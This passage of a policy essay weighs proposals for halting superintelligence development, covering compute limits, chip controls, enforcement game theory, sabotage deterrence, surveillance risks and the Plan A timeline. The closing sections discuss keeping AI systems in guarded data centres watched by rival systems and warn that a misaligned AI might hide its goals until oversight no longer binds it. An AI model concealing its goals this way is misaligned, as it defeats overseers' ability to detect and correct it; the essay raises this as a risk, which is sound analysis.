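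Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell threefold every year, it would drop by a factor of 3.5 billion in twenty years. An H100 could then match a training run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today in under a second. Progress would surely run into limits before that, but even a small fraction of that drop would make any plausible training threshold ineffective. If a research ban slowed progress tenfold, the computation needed would fall only ninefold in twenty years, while a threefold slowdown would allow a fall of about 1,500-fold. A halt of decades therefore depends more on the research ban than on the initial threshold, and research is much harder to verify than chips.

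### Tightening limits, stopping production and dismantling chips

Governments could lower the limits as methods improve, as the draft agreement allows. If methods improve threefold each year, governments would have to divide each limit by three every year to keep the same margin. The cap on uninspected chips would fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. Tightening the limits is easy at first, since it requires only a vote and some more inspections, but within a few years it would bring small laboratories and then individuals under inspection.

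Stopping the production of AI chips would prevent the stock from growing. In Gan's model, the response window would then stay at about its initial length, because only growing computing capacity shortens it. The halt would hurt chip makers and everyone who expected cheaper or more widely available AI, including from existing models.

A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of computing could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years, even without a ban on better methods. If methods kept improving threefold a year, they would be about 14 million times as efficient after 15 years. The claim is therefore plausible only if a shortage of chips would also greatly slow research, by preventing the large experiments researchers need to test their ideas.

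Another participant would go further and dismantle the industry. The United States, its allies and China would destroy much of their stock of AI chips, the most advanced factories, the lithography machines and the equipment for making those machines. They would also disperse the teams who know how to build them. The participant expects that if the agreement later collapsed, states would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, which would give diplomats time to revive the agreement. Plan A would not provide this delay, because its data centres would still exist when the agreement collapsed.

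The proposer first guessed that dismantling would cause at most twice the financial loss of Plan A, and later estimated that the initial stock market crash under Plan A would be 30–50% as large as the crash from full dismantling. Another participant objected that postponing enormous economic growth by a century must be more than twice as bad as postponing it by ten years. The proposer also expected little harm outside the AI industry, which seems too optimistic because the factories that make AI chips also make phone processors.

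Governments would still need a research ban even if they dismantled most AI hardware. If they destroyed 99% of all AI chips and violators lost theirs in the same proportion, a threefold annual improvement in methods would make up for the loss in 4.2 years, and a 20-fold annual improvement would do so in a year and a half. A secret project that kept its chips would have no loss to make up. If a ban slowed research tenfold, making up for the same cut in hardware would take 42 years in the first case and 15 in the second. That is roughly as long a halt as Scher and colleagues want, but governments would have to destroy an industry and then enforce a strict research ban for a generation.

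## Bringing states in and enforcing the rules

A halt that lasts a generation would require governments to keep giving up something valuable while suspecting their rivals of pursuing it. A government might prefer a world without superintelligence to a race to build it, but still gain most by cheating while everyone else complies.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a state and its one rival each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back, with invented payoffs. If the technology were harmless, the state would get 10 if it built alone, 6 if both held back, 4 if both built in a race, and 1 if only the rival built. But suppose each project has an independent chance q of killing everyone, an outcome worth 0. Building alone is then worth 10(1 − q), and a race is worth 4(1 − q)².

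| Outcome for the state | No danger | q = 5% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It builds, the rival holds back | 10 | 9.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Both build | 4 | 3.6 | 1 | 0.04 |
| It holds back, the rival builds | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

When q is 0% or 5%, the state does better by building whether or not its rival does, although both would be better off if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 40% and 75%, building alone is worse for a state than joint restraint, so a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, but one that distrusts its rival still does better by racing, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt. Above 75%, the state does better by holding back even if its rival builds, because a second project would add more danger than advantage.

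The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. It suggests that people who expect some country to break a ban imagine leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The table supports this reasoning, since the same government with the same interests would cheat if the chance of killing everyone were 5% and comply if it were 90%.

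How leaders value the outcomes matters as much as the odds. If they rate extinction at −50 instead of 0, cheating stops being worthwhile once the risk of extinction reaches about 7%. But Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. If leaders consider defeat as bad as extinction, the value of holding back while the rival builds drops from 1 to 0, and joining a race is always better than losing it, however dangerous the race is. Officials have been far more cautious before. When scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

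Detection and punishment can change the calculation for a government that doubts the danger. Take one that puts q at 5%, and suppose that other states have a chance s of stopping its project in time and imposing penalties that leave it with a payoff of 2. Cheating does not pay if

9.5 × (1 − s) + 2 × s ≤ 6,

which requires s to be at least 47%. This s is the chance of timely discovery multiplied by the chance that anyone acts on it. If the government expects inspectors to find 70% of projects and other states to act against 60% of those, s is 42% and cheating pays. If it expects them to act 90% of the time, s is 63% and cheating does not pay. Better inspectors cannot replace a credible response, because even perfect detection would not deter a government that expected others to act less than 47% of the time. As in Gan's model, though, a level of enforcement that makes cheating unprofitable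 would still miss many of the projects that somebody started anyway.

Governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one puts q at 90% and its rival at 5%. The worried government cannot credibly threaten to race, since by its own estimate racing would reduce its payoff from 0.1 to 0.04. It can credibly threaten to stop the rival by other means, because a return to joint restraint would raise its payoff from 0.1 to 6. The website's argument relies on this second kind of threat. Its prediction is that if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all made clear that they would treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives, even a leader who disagreed about the danger would not test them.

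That is plausible if the doubter is a small country, but much less so if it is the United States or China, which no coalition could safely coerce. A doubtful government could also demand concessions in return for restraint, much as North Korea obtained aid for freezing its nuclear programme. The more other governments feared superintelligence, the more it could demand.

### Recruiting members

Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China, because nobody else can force them to comply. They estimate that the United States could pause alone for only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, but that if both countries paused, they would have perhaps a couple of years to recruit or restrain everyone else. Nuclear diplomacy was much slower. France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect.

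The draft agreement offers other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and provides for economic sanctions against those that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues expect that nearly all states would join, some reluctantly, because the United States and China have so much influence. Most countries would give up little, since they have no leading AI laboratory to close, and they would gain protection against mistakes made elsewhere. Access to AI is a strong inducement while a few countries control the chips, but it would become a weaker one if hold-out states learned to make their own.

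Membership would still be unequal. Scher and colleagues would let few other countries join the American-Chinese governing council, so that it can change the rules quickly. But unlike the nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and China would accept the main prohibition themselves, which ought to make the inequality easier for other countries to tolerate.

It is harder to see why the two leaders would sign. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither was worried enough to halt AI development. They therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding the more demanding restrictions as political support grows. In Plan A, China's motive is instead the fear that a growing American lead would leave it powerless. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted online, questions whether China would see its position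 that way. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, but notes that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. As a rising and confident power, China may not believe it needs one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid decline.

One of Plan A's authors conceded that this would weaken the argument for China, but replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. The side that is falling behind usually wants a deal, but the author didn't identify a time when both sides would. The best chance of a deal may come when neither side is confident of winning, or when both fear losing control more than they fear each other.

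### Deciding what to forbid

Willing members would also have to agree on which AI work to forbid. Under Plan A, the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI computing capacity, but would lose its own by doing so. The critic objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before either country resorts to this.

In Plan A's example of such a dispute, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its release. The method would be very profitable, but inspectors test models before release and would miss abilities gained later. Hidden projects could also use the method. Chinese regulators are content with the method, but American regulators want a ban. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. In general, Plan A expects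 a practice to be banned if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

The critic argues that international agreements exist to narrow this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are supposed to do. Few governments would put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how the two would settle disagreements. They might also fear that the rival would use its power for other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' chips. China, in turn, might worry about an unstable American president. Bargaining power also doesn't improve a government's judgement of safety.

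The AI Futures Project replies that its members debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure. They think public research combined with improvised diplomacy would still be a significant improvement on the present. That may be true, but it does not address the critic's point that governments would hesitate to sign.

A treaty can settle in advance what happens while two great powers with vetoes disagree, though no procedure can make them agree. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a medium-sized training run, so a disagreement stops it. In Plan A's example, the company could apparently continue until somebody forced it to stop. Prohibiting training by default is safer, but it gives the more cautious government an advantage, which the other would have to accept when it signed.

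### From diplomacy to force

Inspections do not stop a state that openly violates the rules or never joins. Under the draft agreement, members would respond first with diplomacy, sanctions and export controls, and could then escalate to any means they have of disrupting a project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the more violent steps in greater detail. Together, the two proposals lay out a series of increasingly forceful steps, though a government in a hurry could skip some of them.

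| Step | What other states would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Warn the violator, accuse it publicly, demand inspection | It can go on working during the talks |
| Economic pressure | Impose sanctions and visa bans, stop sales of chips and chip-making machines | Slow, and installed chips keep running |
| Covert sabotage | Use hackers or insiders to spoil training data, software or parameters | The attacker may not know whether it worked |
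| Open cyberattack | Disable cooling systems or power plants | The violator can make repairs and retaliate |
| Physical attack | Destroy data centres or their power supply | Deaths, the risk of war, and surviving copies of the model |
| Wider hostilities | Threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI | Escalation, in the worst case to nuclear war |

The more computing hardware the violator has, the fewer of these steps there is time for. With 100,000 H100s, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about seven hours, but one of 10²⁷ takes nine and a half months. If danger begins near 10²⁷ FLOP, diplomats have some time, but if it begins near 10²⁴, the training would be over before a council could meet. A state that left the agreement openly could use the large data centres it had legally declared, without having to hide or buy anything.

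Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips in place might leave too little time to respond. They still decided against dismantling the industry, to preserve useful AI and make the agreement politically easier to accept, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce would suffice. Hendrycks and colleagues mention an off-switch that both sides could use as one way to make deterrence more stable. It would allow a faster response, but it would also give each side the destructive power that worries Plan A's critic.

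The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts force as a last resort. It argues that saving humanity would justify limited military action, and even a war if the violator chose to escalate. It also calls on governments to announce this clearly beforehand, so that nobody starts a forbidden project thinking the threat is a bluff. The argument is hard to reject if the target is about to build a fatal system. But governments would have to act on intelligence that might be wrong, and after the strikes on Iran, inspectors knew less about its nuclear material than before.

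Failed enforcement could also destroy the agreement. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Members that had complied might then start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals would take these escalating steps even without a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could attack the other with nuclear weapons and survive. A rival's superintelligence would endanger everyone if its makers lost control of it, and would let them dominate everyone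 else if they kept control. States that understand this would not start such a project, because they would expect others to cripple it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation and governments need only recognise it.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium for three reasons. Armed forces want the abilities that would trigger the pause, such as hacking. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of working in secret. And they expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force. These objections don't rule out the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, which includes inspections and provides for disruption. The two plans differ mainly in sequence. Scher and colleagues want governments to negotiate limits and then enforce them, while Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give governments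 the leverage to demand inspections.

Deterrence of this kind has an advantage over a treaty built on fear of extinction, because a government that doesn't believe AI could escape human control may still fear an enemy who controls it. But the threat works only if rivals can detect a project in time, stop it, and survive the retaliation.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to be easy. At most AI companies, they write, a spy would need only one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the messaging program many offices use. That may well be true of today's companies, but a military project could ban both. Even a spy with good access might not learn how close a project was to success, since developers themselves cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do. Plan A's critic sees a similar problem with threatening to destroy computing capacity. Nuclear deterrence benefits from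 radar stations that can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other has them, whereas warnings about AI would come from experts who disagree about what they are seeing.

Uncertain warnings also lead to mistaken attacks. Under MAIM, a state can expect to lose its project if any one of its rivals considers it an unacceptable risk. Suppose that four rivals each have a 3% chance a year of misjudging a harmless project. The chance that at least one of them attacks by mistake is

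1 − 0.97⁴ = 11% a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce such errors through inspections, perhaps by an AI that examines a site's code and reports only whether the site is complying. They call this speculative.

Sabotage may also slow a project without stopping it. Suppose a project needs 24 months of undisturbed work and each successful attack delays it by four months. With one successful attack a year, it would finish in three years. Rivals would need three a year to prevent any progress. Hackers could attack repeatedly without revealing themselves, because training runs often fail without sabotage. But the developer would learn to protect itself, and stolen or backed-up copies of the model's parameters would survive the destruction of a building.

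The obvious way to protect a data centre is to build it deep underground. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished. A project that needed fewer chips, however, would be much cheaper to bury. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. That treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable for three decades, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

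The most serious doubt is whether a nuclear-armed state would tolerate such attacks. Mutual assured destruction keeps a state safe if it does not attack, whereas under MAIM it may have to attack first, against a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons and may regard its AI project as vital. Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in countries that had no nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

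Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain their escalation ladders to one another, prepare cyberattacks so that they seldom need missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. These measures would make a small attack less likely to cause a large war, but they would not get a government to accept the loss of a project on which it had staked its security.

"Superintelligence Strategy" does not expect the stand-off under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to last for decades. It proposes that states use the time to agree on transparency and a safer way to develop AI. MAIM is a credible source of delay and bargaining power, at least between states with good spies and visible data centres. But if it were the whole prevention mechanism, it would depend on rivals repeatedly judging correctly, under pressure, when to attack a nuclear power.

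### Politics in December 2026

In September 2026 some of the leading developers said publicly that the race was too fast. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies admit outside evaluators and coordinate the speed of development, and that governments cooperate worldwide. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Neither company promised to stop if its competitors did not.

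On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and its title is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

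Trump has ruled out stronger measures. In September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which he called "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He added that people had to watch it and be careful.

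His government is nevertheless talking to China. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). LaRoche, whose essay with Panda compared AI with nuclear weapons, thinks such a hotline could be a step in the right direction. He wrote that if AI agents broke into one country's sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how the other would show that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would answer the call. In mid-November the channel was not yet working, and senior officials still mostly contacted each other directly, according to VOA's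 *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. None of the written statements released after the talks included this. China's official news agency reported more generally that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and would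 not prevent either country from training a superintelligence. The next round of the official dialogue was due on 27 November, Taiwan's United Daily News reported.

Competition continued during the talks. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The day before, the State Department had announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, promising to work together against theft and smuggling. The partners include Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based. A Chinese spokeswoman responded that her country opposed closed and exclusive groups in this field. Governments trying to prevent superintelligence would need similar cooperation on chips, but it would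 have to include China.

| Measure | Who accepted it | Binding force |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to admit outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own word |
| White House accord | Six companies | Voluntary |
| Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | A political agreement to communicate |
| Human involvement in military decisions | United States and China | An unwritten understanding |
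| Supply-chain declaration | United States and nine partners | A joint political commitment |
| Chip export restrictions | Imposed by the United States | American law |
| British and American bills against superintelligence | Nobody yet | None unless they pass |

Of the measures in the table, only the export restrictions have legal force, and their purpose is to keep the United States ahead. Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. None of the measures requires a company or government to refrain from building superintelligence.

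Outside government, Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, has called for an international treaty in *TIME* and in an article published by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and says this cannot wait until 2027. She was responding to a warning from Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the MAIM proposal who is now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang wrote on 22 November that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He called for researchers to depart from the "default path", which Meta and other companies are following.

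Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump feels free to approve talks because Trump is confident that the United States is ahead. That confidence may make talks easier, but it also gives the United States less reason to accept a halt. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

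## Surveillance, concentrated power and the end of the restrictions

Chip registers, research bans and the threat of force would give governments new powers over their own citizens as well as over foreign projects. Those powers would have to reach further the more people were able to build a dangerous system. Nick Bostrom has examined this problem for technology in general.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

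Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example is a world in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb. If Szilard explains the danger to his colleagues, he spreads the knowledge, and if he doesn't, few of them will stop publishing. If the government closes the physics departments, the dismissed physicists will speculate about why. Sooner or later the secret gets out, and somebody destroys a city out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happens.

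According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
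- People and states have many different motives. Most act largely out of self-interest, but a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The forum essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* points out that most definitions of a global catastrophe would include such events. These events are far less severe than extinction, so the case against superintelligence rests on a stronger claim than Bostrom's.

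Bostrom distinguishes four ways a technology could be a black ball. He applies only one, the race between developers, to superintelligence. The other AI examples in this table extend his scheme.

| Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | Possible form with superintelligence | What could contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | Nuclear bombs from household materials | Anyone can train one at home | Preventive policing |
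| Powerful actors gain by taking a disastrous risk | A nuclear first strike that goes unpunished | A developer launches an unsafe system because a more reckless rival is close behind | Global governance |
| Many small harms add up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Thousands of researchers each publish a small improvement | Global governance, with enough policing to enforce the rules |
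| Everyone misjudges the technology | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Governments agree that a system is safe, and are wrong | More caution |

Bostrom argues that stopping technological progress altogether would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective inventions. Changing people's motives could help if only a few governments have the technology, but it would do little if anyone can use it. He expects that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk in that second case by only 5% or 10%, because a new weapon might let one person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive. That range covers 3.9 powers of ten. If each power of ten is equally likely, halving the number of willing users offsets only 0.3 of one.

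The two remaining capacities are preventive policing good enough to stop almost any individual or small group before it acts, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons not to. Preventing some dangers would require both, since one state that refused to police its citizens could endanger everyone.

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show how far preventive policing might go. Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software watches the recordings and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Only hours or days might pass between a dangerous discovery and its first use, so governments would have to build the system beforehand and keep it on standby. He acknowledges that this creates a risk of "turnkey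 totalitarianism", even if nobody intends to use the system that way.

### Bostrom's reservations and his critics

Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not conclude that the world should adopt universal surveillance or a world government, since that would require weighing many arguments that he leaves aside. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority punish unusual ways of life. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better one. Stronger control at home may also make conflict between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

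The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable to anything like easy nuclear bombs, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) he also warns against relying too heavily on governance. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts some export controls and checks on customers but argues that more severe controls carry greater risks and that "drastic measures also risk doom". This objection is strong against a panopticon on permanent standby but much weaker against a register of data centres.

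Bostrom's paper supports the same distinction. He wants ubiquitous surveillance for a general ability to survive unforeseen black balls. For known dangers, he suggests targeted measures that give partial protection, such as having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA so that laboratories don't need their own machines. Keeping AI chips in declared data centres follows the same principle, and it works as long as dangerous training needs equipment that few people own.

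### How much surveillance prevention needs

As long as training a dangerous system takes thousands of chips, governments can watch chip factories, data centres and some researchers, and leave nearly everyone else alone. If ordinary computers became sufficient, governments would have to watch everyone who owned one. The proposals all start from a world where training requires data centres, but they differ in how they would keep it that way.

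| Proposal | Whom governments would monitor | How it deals with ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and thousands or tens of thousands of researchers | A research ban is meant to keep them too weak |
| Plan A | Chip makers, AI companies and their data centres | The deal should achieve its aims before they suffice |
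| Sabotage between rivals (MAIM) | Other states' large projects | It works only against projects that spies can find |
| Indefinite prohibition | Chip owners at first, perhaps everyone later | Governments must stop progress in computing or inspect homes |

One of the deadlines in *Introducing Plan A* would arrive when academic-grade hardware could train a dangerous AI, before ordinary computers could. Scott Alexander thinks stopping progress before then could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown.

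Critics of Plan A have called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon", a charge Alexander answers in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The charge is wrong for the plan's early years, since a government learns almost nothing about anyone's private life by regulating industrial data centres. It is harder to dismiss for later years. If production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, Plan A might involve tradable quotas, or consumer chips redesigned so that they cannot train AI.

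Owners of powerful home computers object to both ideas. They argue that graphics and AI use the same kind of arithmetic, so a chip that blocked only AI would have to monitor its owner's work. Manufacturers would also design products just below any legal limit, which would push officials to widen the rules. Defenders reply that AI chips are specialised enough that the limit could be set well above gaming computers. They are probably right for now, but home users would lose that protection once ordinary hardware could do what the forbidden chips once did.

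One supporter of a long halt would avoid this choice by having manufacturers stop improving chips before they become so powerful that only total surveillance could contain them. This supporter thinks the choice is more than a century away and that engineers could use the time to develop hardware that proves what it is doing without exposing private data. A century is optimistic, given how fast methods and hardware have been improving. A freeze on all computing would also move towards the general stagnation that Bostrom considers a catastrophe, though it would intrude less on private life than cameras in every home.

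### The dangers of the mechanism itself

Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse the centralised data centres, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. Secrecy would make this easier, because a government could accuse a critic of forbidden research and withhold the evidence by arguing that publishing it would teach others the method. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it, and so that each official sees only the information they need. He does not say how likely this is to work.

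A second danger is a lasting monopoly. The American-Chinese council would control the limits on training, the exemptions and the trade in chip-making machines. Its two members could grant exemptions to their own industries, refuse them to others and keep finding reasons why the emergency had not ended. Plan A tries to avoid this by having several companies in several countries reach the same level of AI. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing. The United States and China would still decide together how capable the systems could become.

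The restrictions would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues would keep today's models in use but expect losses for industry and financial markets. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that even AI frozen at its present level would transform society over 20 years as much as the internet did. But a halt might delay cures for diseases that kill millions of people a year. Alexander adds that advanced AI might reduce other dangers, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. As researchers make AI safer, the risk from AI falls while the accumulated risk from everything else rises, so at some point further delay does more harm than good. He thinks that point is decades away rather than centuries.

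Finally, the mechanism could collapse and leave the world in a faster race than before. Kokotajlo expects that if countries kept building data centres during a pause, they might resume with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, work that took a year before the pause would take about four months with the tenfold increase and five weeks with the hundredfold one. Plan A therefore provides for the destruction of data centres built after the deal. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that they could be destroyed without an attack on either country's own territory. If chip production had stopped completely, the race would restart more slowly, but governments would have given up years of improvements in computing.

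### Does racing concentrate power more?

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. A private company, perhaps working with government agencies, would probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If it were aligned, one to ten people might control it and gain unrivalled economic and military power, and nobody could remove them. The halt would give the world time to set up institutions to prevent this. They add that the American government already monitors people, controls exports and restricts nuclear research. Narrowly defined powers, control by several countries and public reporting could limit abuse.

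The comparison is convincing for the early years. A chip inspectorate can harass a company or a researcher, but it cannot replace an army or a workforce, as an obedient superintelligence might. Kokotajlo draws a similar contrast with nuclear weapons, which do little to help a president become a dictator at home.

But the reply holds only if a superintelligence's makers can control it. If an unaligned one kills everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, nobody ends up with a monopoly. Their argument about power therefore strengthens the case for a halt mainly for people who are more optimistic about alignment than they are. They also compare the halt with an unrestrained race. Plan A would slow that race and spread the technology among several countries, so it might reduce the danger of a monopoly with fewer restrictions on research.

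Delay does not guarantee better institutions either. The governments that ran the mechanism could use the time to entrench themselves, and they would be the obvious candidates to control whatever came next. The case for delay would be weakest if prevention eventually required monitoring every home computer. A government with that much information about its citizens could become as hard to remove as the small group that Scher and colleagues want to stop.

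### When the halt would end

Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting their halt open to debate. They suggest four:

- a strong alignment research field that has solved problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution.

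World leaders might also want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability. That list omits public consent, which the Future of Life Institute's statement requires. The governing council would presumably have the final say, so the decision would initially rest with two governments that could gain enormously from declaring the problem solved. Even an honest council would have difficulty judging whether it was solved, because researchers could build a track record only on weaker systems, and success with those might not carry over to a superintelligence.

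The halt is meant to continue if nobody solves alignment. Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but could easily be too short. They call relying on AI systems to do the alignment research quickly "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes", because early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build.

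Plan A is a slower version of that gamble, with safeguards. The AI Futures Project assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, so the plan would delay it by about ten years.

| Period | What happens under Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2028–2029 | The United States proposes the deal; countries declare their chips and stop new training runs for a time |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes in monitored data centres; both governments raise the permitted level of ability together |
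| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at the level of top human experts; huge numbers of AI systems work on alignment |
| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs, and everyone receives a share of the wealth that AI produces |
| Around 2040 | If governments are very certain that the systems are aligned, they hand them control of the most dangerous powers, including nuclear weapons; superintelligence follows |

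During the pause, researchers would keep the AI systems in guarded data centres, set rival systems to watch them and test the defences constantly. They would first try to make expert-level systems honest, then use these to design systems whose safety people could understand or even prove. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve it within a few years.

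Most of the evidence for ending the pause would come from the systems being examined. Kokotajlo warns that a clever, misaligned AI might hide its goals until it no longer needed to, so even many years of good behaviour would prove little. Proofs that people or simpler programs could check would be much better evidence, but nobody knows whether such proofs are possible. If governments wrongly concluded that the systems were aligned, the handover would give unaligned AI control of nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo estimates that even if the world adopted Plan A, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%, more than the 10% that Scher and colleagues regard as unacceptable. He defends the plan as better than the alternatives.

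Plan A also lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander would accept a wait until 2100 if the AI systems asked for it, although he assumes that aligned systems would by then control the weapons and keep the peace. Without aligned systems, the plan's deadlines would still apply, because secret projects would be catching up, ordinary hardware would be improving and the deal might be weakening. Governments would also have to contain a vast number of expert-level AI systems, which would be much harder than continuing a halt begun before such systems existed.

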